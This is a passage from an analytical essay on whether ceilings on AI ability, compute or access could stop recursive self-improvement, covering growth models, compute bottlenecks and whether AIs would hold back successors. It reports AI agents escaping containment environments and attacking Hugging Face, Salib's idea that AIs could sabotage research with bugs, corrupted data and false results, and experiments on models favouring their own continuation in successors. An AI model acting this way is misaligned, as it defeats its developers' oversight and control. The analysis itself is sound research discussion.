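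He also proposes combining several limited AI systems with ordinary software. The combined system could be highly capable even if no part came close to a general, autonomous intelligence. It could also be safer than a single large model, because people would monitor the connections between the parts and could inspect the intermediate results. But if a company replaced those people with another AI to save time, the system could become autonomous without any of the original parts becoming more capable.

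Bostrom's "stunting" is a broader method that limits either a system's intelligence or the information it receives. Luuk reports Bostrom's observation that limiting a system's intellect also limits its usefulness, and that if the system were stunted radically, some other system would start the intelligence explosion. Bostrom also thought that withholding information was an unreliable check on a superintelligence, which might work out a great deal from very little evidence. If so, a filter would be least reliable for the most intelligent models, though Rathi and Radford found no such weakening at the model sizes they tested.

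On the capability scale, the frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, a developer that stunted its models by freezing them while its rivals continued would, after two years, be roughly as far behind as GPT-4 was behind GPT-5. Few customers would pay the same price for the older model. A milder limit would hurt the developer's sales less, but it would leave its models closer to the level at which they could help build their successors.

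### Limiting access and knowledge instead

Luuk's alternative is to restrict what AI knows and can do. In his account, a system can affect the world by using intelligence to discover something new, following a procedure somebody else has worked out, or using power people have already given it. A limit on intelligence affects only the first of these. A simple program with authority over a power grid could still cause a disaster, much as rulers of ordinary ability have caused enormous harm because they inherited control of a state.

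He also argues that intelligence achieves little without knowledge. Archimedes was probably as able as later mathematicians and physicists, but he could not have discovered relativity without the mathematics and measurements that came long after him. A superintelligence would have the same problem with anything that nobody had measured. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but could not confirm its existence until 2012.

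Luuk's model limits how much intelligence can speed up discovery. At each step, an agent chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a share r of the hypotheses are productive. Its chance of choosing a productive one is β + (1 − β)r. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with β of 0.9 has a 91 per cent chance and an agent with β of 0.1 has a 19 per cent chance, so the more intelligent agent progresses 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, its advantage approaches but never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two values of β.

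This limit arises because intelligence in the model only helps an agent choose from an existing list of hypotheses. A better researcher can also think of unlisted hypotheses, or design one experiment that replaces ten. Both would matter in AI research, so the true advantage could be much greater than 9.

Luuk also objects to limits on intelligence on grounds of timing. If AI improves itself very quickly, nobody will be able to reduce a running system's intelligence in time. If it improves slowly enough for people to intervene, they will also have time to restrict its knowledge and actions. This is a good argument against waiting until a system looks dangerous before trying to make it less intelligent, but it does not work against a compute cap or a data filter, which developers apply before the system exists.

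Access and knowledge are also hard to restrict in an AI that does AI research, the case that matters most for a singularity. Such a system needs to read about AI, write code and run experiments, so its developer gives it the knowledge and access that Luuk would limit. Requiring approval for important steps, such as starting a large training run, would slow the work, as it did in Luuk's digital simulation. But even with approvals, a highly intelligent agent in that simulation finished 18 times as fast as one that chose almost at random.

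The best reason to limit ability as well is that more capable systems are better at getting around restrictions. Before OpenAI resumed training in October 2026, its agents found previously unknown flaws in the environments that were supposed to contain them. Luuk accepts that controlling a superintelligence's access would be futile if every complex system had a flaw that it would find and exploit. He denies that superintelligence guarantees this, since the system would also have to reach the flaw and act before anyone responded. He may be right, but a less capable system is less likely to find the flaw. A developer could use a compute cap to keep its models' hacking skills below those of the people guarding them, at least until better algorithms produced more skilled models with the same compute.

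## Would a ceiling stop recursive self-improvement?

Premise 5 of the argument from survival is that systems below the limit cannot bring about superintelligence. If the limit covers everything anyone ever builds, this is true by definition, because a superintelligence would be above the limit. But such a limit depends entirely on premise 4, and premise 5 adds nothing. Premise 5 matters if somebody might one day build above the limit, and the question is then whether the permitted systems would make that easier.

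Chalmers thinks people are probably already at a take-off point, at least for abilities such as programming. If so, they can build a system more capable than themselves without help from AI. A ceiling that kept AI at human level would not remove that ability, and it would leave people with many human-level AI assistants.

His discussion of brain emulation shows how such assistants might get past a ceiling. A faithful software copy of a human brain would be about as intelligent as the original, and making the copy more faithful would not make it more intelligent, so emulation has something like a built-in ceiling. Chalmers thinks it could still speed up the path to AI+, because emulated people on faster hardware, or in large groups, could work on methods without this ceiling. AI systems held at human level could also work on such methods.

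A limit on AI might also leave people free to enhance their own brains. Chalmers suspects that enhanced brains with a biological core would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because biology limits their speed. But the enhanced people might still be able to design a machine that exceeds the limit on AI.

### What happens when a ceiling fails

Most mathematical models of self-improvement start from the equation dA/dt = kAʳ. Here A is ability, t is time, k sets the overall speed and r sets how much greater ability speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, a system twice as able improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is more than 1, doubling ability more than doubles the speed of improvement, and the equation gives infinite ability at a finite date.

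Suppose r is 1.5, k is 1 per year and ability starts at 1. The solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)². Ability reaches 10 after 1.37 years and 100 after 1.8 years, and becomes infinite after 2 years.

Now suppose governments hold AI at 10 for five years and then give up. Development resumes where it stopped, and ability reaches 100 about five months later. The ceiling has bought the five years for which it held, but people then have very little time to react. How little depends on r:

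| r | Time from 1 to 10 | Time from 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 years | 13.7 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 5 months |
| 2 | 11 months | 33 days |

After a ceiling fails, people have more than a decade to impose another if r is 0.5, but about a month if r is 2. A lower ceiling would give them more warning. If r is 1.5, ability takes 15 months to go from 2 to 100, compared with 5 months from 10 to 100.

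These figures assume that nothing else improves while the ceiling holds. If better chips and human research doubled k in the meantime, the five months would shrink to about two and a half.

### Why ability would not become infinite

In the equation, ability improves continuously, but a new model takes time to design and train. Ord shows that this changes the result a great deal. Suppose ability in the example instead rises once every six months, by half its current yearly rate. It goes from 1 to 1.5, then to 2.4 and 4.3, and reaches only 8.8 after two years, when ability in the continuous version becomes infinite. It reaches about 72 after three years and 4,100 after four.

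With a fixed generation time, ability can never become infinite, however large the gain in each round, because only finitely many rounds occur before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that ability becomes infinite at a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period and the gains add up without limit. Rounds that keep halving in length, as in Yudkowsky's example, would meet the first condition. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would not fit into any finite period, because their total length grows without limit.

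Ord reports that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who research AI takeoff, did not expect AI systems to keep making their successors faster to train indefinitely. If the time between generations stops falling at some minimum, Ord thinks growth during an explosion would plausibly accelerate while machines took over research from people and generations got shorter. It would then continue exponentially at machine speed and eventually level off.

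This rules out the strictest sense of "singularity" but not an intelligence explosion. In one of Ord's examples, a system improves by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on. Its ability never becomes infinite, but with monthly compounding it would be about 80 million times as high after two years. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year.

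A legal speed limit has the same weakness. A rule that allowed ability to double only once every six months would rule out divergence, but it would permit ten doublings in five years, a 1,024-fold rise. Thorstad cites two defenders of the singularity hypothesis, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whose minimum target is intelligence 100 to 1,000 times the human level. A developer whose AI started at human level could pass that target within five years without breaking the speed limit. If the law allowed one doubling every two years, the same rise would take twenty years.

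Under Amodei's proposal, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. This would instead set a minimum time for each round of improvement. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most about four rounds a year. If every round doubled ability, ability would grow 16-fold a year, compared with fourfold under the six-month speed limit. The wait also wouldn't limit the gain from each round, so a developer could make up for fewer rounds with larger improvements.

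### A hundred thousand permitted researchers

A ceiling on each system's abilities would still let companies run as many systems as they can afford. Suppose no AI may be better at research than a good human researcher. A company with 1,000 human researchers could run 100,000 AI systems at that level, each working ten times as fast as a person. Together, the systems would do as much work as a million people, or 1,000 times as much as the human staff.

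A thousand times the work would speed up progress less than a thousandfold, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. If the pace of progress grows with the square root of labour, the company's research goes about 32 times as fast, and a year's progress takes less than 12 days. The square root is only an assumption. Research would go about 8 times as fast if the pace grew with labour to the power 0.3, and about 126 times as fast if the power were 0.7. All these figures assume that the company has enough computation for all the systems' experiments.

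Ord describes a model from growth economics in which this workforce creates a feedback loop. Its equation is dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β), where L is research labour, δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ reflects duplicated work and β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Davidson and colleagues let A stand for the efficiency with which AI uses computation. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. This gives the earlier growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β.

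No individual system in this model has to become more intelligent, so a ceiling on ability would not prevent what Ord calls a labour explosion. The AI researchers allowed under the ceiling would become cheaper to run, the company would run more of them, and they would find further savings. If somebody later broke the ceiling, they could build the new system with an enormous research workforce and far better algorithms.

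*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a different model of the loop, which favours premise 5. In its basic version, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. A hard ceiling on capability breaks this loop. The only remaining feedback is the direct effect of old ideas on new ones, which has been far too weak to sustain acceleration in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

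The two models give different results because only Davidson's lets better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers. This is realistic, since developers can often use a better algorithm to get the same ability from a smaller, cheaper AI model, and so run more copies of it. A ceiling on ability would therefore probably slow recursive self-improvement without stopping it, unless it also restricted how many copies a company could run.

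The ceiling would also have to cover the right abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Its condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate depends only on the narrow capabilities, and a limit on average test scores could miss them.

Premise 5 is more plausible for a ceiling below human level. In Tadepalli's model, better technology lets each unit of computation do more AI research and reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. A ceiling on ability could stop that share from shrinking. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. If tasks that originally took a tenth of the researchers' time still had to go at human speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast, even if AI did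 everything else instantly. If those tasks originally took a hundredth of the time, the limit would be a hundred times as fast.

A company could get around part of this limit by hiring more people for the remaining tasks. It would also have a strong incentive to automate them, because each one would hold up the rest of the work. A regulator would need to identify those tasks and keep AI bad at them. Even then, if a tenth of the work remained human, the ceiling would allow up to a tenfold speed-up, which Ord considers dangerous.

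### Whether fixed computation would stop the loop

AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and for their experiments. If the supply of chips were fixed, they might produce better ideas faster than anyone could test them. The dispute is over how far they could compensate by choosing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on smaller models or learning more from each result. Davidson's model allows explosive growth on fixed computation because it leaves out any separate need for experiments.

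Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the disagreement into one number, σ, which measures how easily cognitive labour can replace computation in research. If σ is 0, it cannot replace computation at all. If σ is above 1, researchers can go a long way without more chips. Suppose labour rises 1,000-fold, computation stays fixed and the two have equal weight in research effort. If progress grows with the square root of that effort, the results are:

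| σ | Increase in research effort | Increase in pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330-fold | 18-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 0 | None | None |

The 32-fold speed-up from the previous example could therefore fall to 18-fold or disappear. In the long run, if σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require new ideas to become so much easier to find as algorithms improve that human researchers alone could have caused one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that λ be greater than β.

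The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computation became cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. The companies bought much more computation for each employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour and computation are good substitutes.

But the largest models also grew. Useful experiments may have to be close to those models in size, in which case experiments became more expensive even as calculations became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allow for this, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

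Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rest on 27 yearly observations from four companies, with some salaries and chip prices partly guessed. Whitfill and Wu also assume that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computation for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If the assumed ratio is wrong by a constant factor, the estimate of σ does not change, but if the true ratio changed over time, it could. Whitfill and Wu accept that the estimate based on large experiments "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

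A cap on computation would work much better if that estimate were right, but it would have to freeze research computation as well as the size of training runs. Capping only the size of training runs could even loosen the bottleneck. In this version of the model, research depends on how many near-frontier experiments a company can do, which is its research computation divided by the size of a frontier run. If the law froze the size of frontier runs while a company's supply of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, roughly the recent rate for chips overall, the number of these experiments the company could do would also grow 3.3-fold a year.

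AI might also reduce the need for large experiments. If researchers could accurately predict the result of a frontier run from a run a thousandth the size, the same chips would support a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed, but a better AI researcher might improve it.

Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithmic gains depend on scale, which is another reason to doubt an explosion on fixed computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports their estimate that pretraining algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Over five years, the frontier rate would multiply efficiency by about 98 and the small-scale rate by less than 8. But these estimates come from a period when human researchers had more computation to use every year, so they are weak evidence of what a vastly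 larger workforce would find if it had to concentrate on small runs.

### Would growth fade without a ceiling?

Premise 5 could also be true because self-improvement stops before reaching superintelligence, whatever builders do. This would make a singularity unlikely, but it would also make the ceiling unnecessary, so it only partly helps the argument from survival.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect growth to fade, mainly that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more on researchers and equipment. Greater intelligence would not solve this problem for AI systems doing research, because they too would run out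 of easy discoveries.

He adds that a single component that is hard to improve can slow down the rest. New chips need mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times faster overnight. He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

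Thorstad therefore thinks that the singularity hypothesis needs unusually strong evidence, and that a short run of fast growth isn't enough. For example, in 1960 researchers extended the trend in world population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

This is a serious problem for Chalmers, whose main evidence for the proportionality thesis is a comparison between Turing and an average person. Chalmers suggests that only a small difference in design ability separated Turing, who invented the computer, from people who invented nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many people as intelligent as Turing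 could not have done what Turing did.

His evidence on diminishing returns is less damaging to the growth models, because they already include diminishing returns. In the chip industry, for example, if hardware capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about 3 million-fold, while research productivity fell only 18-fold. With λ at 1, this gives a β of about 0.2. If AI had supplied the research labour, and that labour had grown in proportion to hardware capacity, r would have been about 1.8. This shows that ideas can become much harder to find without stopping a feedback loop. It does not show that hardware could have exploded, because chip factories would still have taken years to build. The linear gains in chess are also weak evidence, since they are linear only on the Elo scale.

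Thorstad also allows that diminishing returns may not matter much for advances that go only a little beyond current knowledge. Growth might therefore fade only after producing a large number of systems somewhat better than the best human hackers and strategists. Those systems could be dangerous enough to make their builders fear for their lives, even if none were a thousand times as intelligent as the builders.

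*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) starts from Bostrom's formula, in which the speed of self-improvement equals the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence while resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate and there is no explosion.

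Benthall then asks how a system could become better at prediction by changing only itself. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions before it sees any data, and to get new data it has to interact with the world.

These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't say how close today's systems are to them. Developers can also give a system more chips and data between rounds of self-improvement. The argument works better as advice about where to put a ceiling. Restrictions on hardware and new data would cut off the two sources of improvement that a system cannot replace by rewriting its own code.

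### A mathematical guarantee against a singularity

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) claims that power caps, limits on processing speed and compulsory evaluations could provably prevent a runaway. The paper compares the growth rate of capability, I, with aIᵖ. If capability always grows at least that fast and p is greater than 1, it becomes infinite by the time I₀^(1−p)/(a(p − 1)), where I₀ is its starting level. With a and I₀ at 1 and p at 1.5, this is two years, as in the earlier example. Capability never becomes infinite if it grows no faster than aIᵖ, p is 1 or less and a stays bounded.

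The mathematics is standard, but the measure of capability does not fit it. Jafari and colleagues define capability by how far a model's test losses, its average errors on a fixed set of tasks, have fallen towards the lowest possible level. Losses cannot fall below that level, so even a perfect system would have a finite score. If the losses start at twice their minimum, for example, the score can rise by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The paper's definition of a singularity also includes an infinitely fast rise to a finite score, but that would mean only that a model had suddenly become very good at a fixed set of tests.

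The paper proposes to estimate p from records of past progress. The answer can depend on how each loss is scaled, although the paper claims it would not. If ability doubles every year, p is 1, but the same progress measured on a logarithmic scale such as Elo gives a p of 0.

The proposed guarantee is also too weak to protect anyone. Keeping p at 1 prevents infinite growth, which physics would prevent anyway, but still allows exponential growth. A power cap would limit computation but might not change p, because better algorithms could keep increasing what AI can do with the permitted power. Builders who want to survive need a limit on how capable AI becomes, and a proof that its capability stays finite does not provide one.

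### Where the loop stood in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues published in September 2026, estimates how close AI research is to accelerating on its own. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Algorithms must become about 15 per cent more efficient to raise the score by one point. In recent years, a 1 per cent increase in research effort has coincided with roughly a 1 per cent improvement in algorithmic efficiency. For self-improvement to sustain itself, each one-point gain must therefore make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, so that researchers can find the next improvement as quickly as the last.

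The paper roughly estimates that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, which is about three-fifths of what the loop needs to sustain itself. A loop of this strength still speeds up research. If people and chips alone would have brought a 10 per cent improvement, the feedback adds 6 per cent, then 3.6 per cent and so on, for a total of about 25 per cent. But progress would slow if the supply of people and chips stopped growing.

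Cunningham and colleagues call the estimate very rough, and its conclusion depends on how fast algorithms improve. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times, which covers more of the development process. If research inputs still triple each year, the higher rate lowers the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7, so 9 per cent would be enough. But research inputs may now be more than tripling each year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has risen that much faster than results, the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

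The evidence on productivity comes mostly from the companies and their staff. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gives a corresponding figure of about 4 times. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic report that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These figures measure different things, and an engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. But they all suggest that AI now contributes a good deal to AI research.

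AI models have had mixed results on tests of research skill. They generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they still fail most complex debugging tasks. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Another found that AI was weak at choosing what to study and at carrying out the work. If these weaknesses last, AI research will still be limited by its need for people, a limit that a ceiling below human level would otherwise have to preserve deliberately.

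AI may also help most with the improvements that are easiest to check, such as making code run faster on a particular chip. Some of these have little room left. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the easy gains run out. At first, a spurt could look like the beginning of an explosion.

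This makes it hard to decide when to impose a ceiling. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove whether growth will explode, because that depends on what happens at levels of ability nobody has reached. Current estimates are near the threshold, where small errors matter most. The generation time is much easier to measure, and Ord suggests governments could require frontier developers to report it, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows. If the reported times fell from months to weeks, regulators would know they had less time to act, even if nobody could agree on how intelligent the models were.

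## Would AI systems hold back their own successors?

Once AI does AI research, an AI may be the one deciding whether to build something more capable. The argument from survival would then apply to that AI too. A more capable successor with different goals could replace it or take its resources, so an AI able to start an intelligence explosion might choose not to. Superintelligence might then not arrive even after systems pass the take-off point.

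Chalmers suggests two reasons AI+ systems might not create successors. People might design them to be disinclined to do so, or the systems might be intelligent enough to realise that successors are against their interests. The first is another imposed ceiling, on AI's goals instead of its abilities, and a developer could remove it with more training. The second doesn't depend on a designer, but it contradicts the usual view. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence, predicts that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal.

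### Gans's paperclip model

In a well-known example of Bostrom's, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans asks whether such an AI would ever gain the power to do this.

His model is an economy in which ownership depends on strength rather than trade. Each person has a strength s between 0 and 1 and holds resources f(s). Anyone can take everything from anyone weaker at no cost, and people cannot join forces. The paperclip AI starts with no strength and no resources, but it can buy strength y for c(y). It can then take the resources of everyone weaker, so it chooses y to maximise ∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y).

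If each increase in strength always brings in more resources than it uses up, the AI continues until it has taken everything. Suppose everyone holds the same amount, the total is 1, and reaching strength y uses up c(y) = y²/4. The AI then raises its strength to 1, which uses a quarter of the world's resources, and makes paperclips from the rest. If reaching each level of strength takes four times as many resources, the AI stops at 0.5 and leaves the stronger half of humanity alone.

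Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain strength it needs a subordinate that specialises in doing so. The paperclip AI now has the same control problem as its makers. For Gans, a control problem arises when a new AI has different interests from its creator, wants more resources than its creator and everyone weaker hold combined, and is stronger than its creator. The power-seeking subordinate meets all three conditions. It would spend everything, including the paperclip AI's own resources, on gaining more power and make no paperclips. The paperclip AI can make at least some paperclips without the subordinate, so it never switches the subordinate on.

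The paperclip AI does switch on research AIs, which find better ways to make paperclips. It can withhold resources from them because they don't gather power. They also have the same reason as their creator not to switch on an AI that seeks power. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI could get resources only through voluntary trade, and that people would be no worse off for its existence.

Even if this is right, it doesn't rule out a singularity. The AI in the model is already superintelligent, in the sense that it understands how to improve itself and everything that would follow. It still creates research AIs, and nothing in the model stops them from becoming better at AI research. It gives up power, which Gans treats as separate from research ability. That separation looks doubtful after OpenAI's agents used their programming skills to reach the live internet. If research ability brings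 power, the paperclip AI has a reason to hold back research AIs too, and the model becomes a better argument against an intelligence explosion.

One objection Gans considers is that the paperclip AI might give its subordinate a safer goal, such as collecting resources and handing them over. But the subordinate would have to judge when its work was finished. If it saw any chance that its creator might need it again, it would have a reason to stay on and gather more power, and it would be stronger than its creator.

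He leaves the second objection open. An AI that could gain power by changing itself, and could commit the changed version to its original goal, would not need a subordinate. The model's earlier result would then apply again, and the AI would take everything if gaining strength took few enough resources.

### Salib's argument

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, tries to reach a broader conclusion without relying on specialised subordinates. His argument has three premises:

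1. An AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the improved version.
2. AIs that recognise this danger are more likely to appear than AIs that do not, or that have already made improvement safe.
3. AIs that recognise the danger could together prevent improvement.

He uses "fear" as a metaphor. The argument needs only an AI that pursues goals and acts as if it feared losing them.

The first premise is that a more capable successor could threaten an AI for the same reasons that AI could threaten humans with extinction. A highly capable system can have almost any goal, most goals give it reasons to acquire resources and protect itself, and nobody knows how to make its goals match its maker's. Salib argues that an AI would not guarantee a match by giving its successor the objective its own programmers used, because the goals an AI acquires in training can differ from that objective.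 An AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal into the right shape. If it trained a successor on the same objective, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The first AI would consider this a failure, no matter how many paperclips the successor made.

Experiments have shown the same kind of mismatch. In one that Salib describes, an AI learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. Researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, and it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. An AI's acquired goals are spread across billions of parameters, so it may be no better than its developers at finding them and passing them on to a successor.

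The second premise depends on which of three abilities an AI acquires first: improving itself, recognising the danger, or aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib provisionally rates how dangerous each order would be for people.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
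| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He expects the easiest ability to come first and thinks the third row is the most likely. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He also argues that an AI must recognise the danger before it can solve alignment, and that there are many more ways to build a capable AI than one that is both capable and aligned. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is up to the AIs.

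Salib infers too quickly that an AI will avoid a danger it recognises. He notes that GPT-4 could already explain the risk that one AI poses to another. Later models can too, and they contribute a good deal to the research that produces their successors. He could reply that these models have no lasting goals to protect. If so, AI without such goals can keep the loop going.

Salib's third premise holds only if AIs can avoid the race that he thinks people are losing. He suggests that they could show each other their code, or predict one another's choices if they are copies of the same model. There may also be very few of them at first. Sharing code is hard to reconcile with his first premise, since an AI that cannot find its own goals among its parameters would struggle to check another's. Salib acknowledges that this may be a hard problem. Copies have a better chance of cooperating, and the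 agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate.

An agreement among AIs would not stop people from building the next system themselves. Salib suggests that the AIs could prevent this by corrupting data, adding bugs, damaging hardware or producing false results that mislead researchers. Such a ceiling might prevent a singularity, but only because AI systems had learned to defeat their developers, so people who wanted a ceiling to stay in control would already have lost control.

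### When a successor is worth the risk

Salib expects a rational AI to wait until it has solved alignment. An AI that maximizes how much of its goal it achieves on average might not wait. Suppose it would achieve 1 unit of its goal by staying as it is, G units through a successor that shares the goal, and nothing through one that does not. If p is the chance that the successor shares the goal, building the successor achieves more on average whenever pG is greater than 1.

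A successor that would achieve twice as much is worth building only if the chance that it will pursue its creator's goal is above 50 per cent. If it would achieve 100 times as much, any chance above 1 per cent is enough. Gans's paperclip AI always refuses to build one because the power-seeking subordinate is certain to take everything, which makes that chance zero. An AI with a modest goal that it can already achieve also has little reason to take the risk.

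Pressure from rivals lowers the threshold. Salib points out that developers are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones, which he treats as an extra reason for AIs to obstruct human research. But it also gives an AI a reason to build its own successor before someone else builds one with different goals. If the AI expects to achieve only 0.1 units before its developers replace it, and G is 100, any chance above 0.1 per cent is enough to justify building a successor.

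An AI might also find alignment easier than people do, because a simple goal is easier to pass on than the whole range of human values, and an AI could experiment on copies of itself. Salib replies that if alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI. That is reassuring about whose goals a superintelligence would have, but it does not make a superintelligence less likely, because an AI would lose its reason to hold back no matter who solved alignment. In a passage from the scenario *AI 2027* quoted in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a system called Agent-4 must work out how to align Agent-5 to itself before it can safely build it, so Agent-4 treats alignment as part of the project instead of a reason to abandon it.

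### Improving without changing goals

An AI might avoid the problem by modifying itself instead of building a separate successor. Salib, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, answers that the modified system could still end up with different goals and would then want to keep them. This is a good reply when improvement means more training, but it is weaker when the AI gets faster chips or runs the same calculations more efficiently, because neither has to change its goals.

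Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively safe form of self-improvement, but says that an AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. An AI company would buy the chips. He also warns that copies can become rivals if each values only what it achieves itself, and that large groups can behave in ways none of their members intended. These are real risks for the AI, but a company can run a growing workforce of copies whether or not the copies would have chosen it. A labour explosion can happen without any individual system changing its goals.

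*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) gives some evidence on whether goals survive self-modification. In 54 runs, six models repeatedly revised themselves. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared among the stated values in most of each model's runs, and remained there even after more than 100 modifications. Whether and when a model stopped changing itself depended mainly on the model, not on whether its task was to become better or happier. The stability of these values is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4o continued for over 100 rounds with changes that a blind judge could not tell from the previous versions, and a model that barely changes has little opportunity to lose its values.

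*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) found that coding agents given different starting values, such as openness or conservation, performed differently on a programming benchmark. When the agents could rewrite their values in every round, the gap between the best and worst shrank about threefold. Agents that started with openness lost some of their advantage, and those that started with conservation improved. This supports Salib's claim that self-improvement can change an AI's goals, but it counts against his claim that an AI will try to prevent the change, because these agents altered their starting values when they had the chance.

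### Tests of current models

In Salib's argument, an AI that does not value its own survival can still have a reason to resist replacement, because its successor might abandon its goal. An AI that wants only to do what its developers ask has no such reason, and current models may be closer to this kind of AI than to the paperclip AI.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked five open-weight models to choose how to train a successor. In the scenario, the model has developed a much more capable system on its operator's instructions and will be retired once that system is in use. It can train the successor to be its own continuation, to obey the old model before the operator, or to follow the operator. The original models chose to have the successor follow the operator 96 per cent of the time.

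Hao and Ho also trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions. Averaged over the five models, the answers were:

| What the model learned to identify with | Own continuation | Obeys the old model | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its parameters | 11% | 4% | 85% |
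| Its running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

A successor can carry on an AI's goal or model family, but not its particular set of parameters. Models that identified with something a successor could carry on were much more likely to make the successor their continuation. They were also more willing to let an operator shut them down if an identical copy took over. Goal-trained models agreed to this 95 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the original models. Self-preservation can therefore give an AI a reason to build successors, contrary to the argument from survival.

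The original models also showed a preference. In another scenario, in which no backup would remain, they chose 98 per cent of the time to build a successor that kept their own preferences. All these results come from multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and none of the questions let the model refuse to build the successor. A similar question in *Alignment Pretraining*, about whether to give a successor the developers' goals or the model's own, also has no option to refuse.

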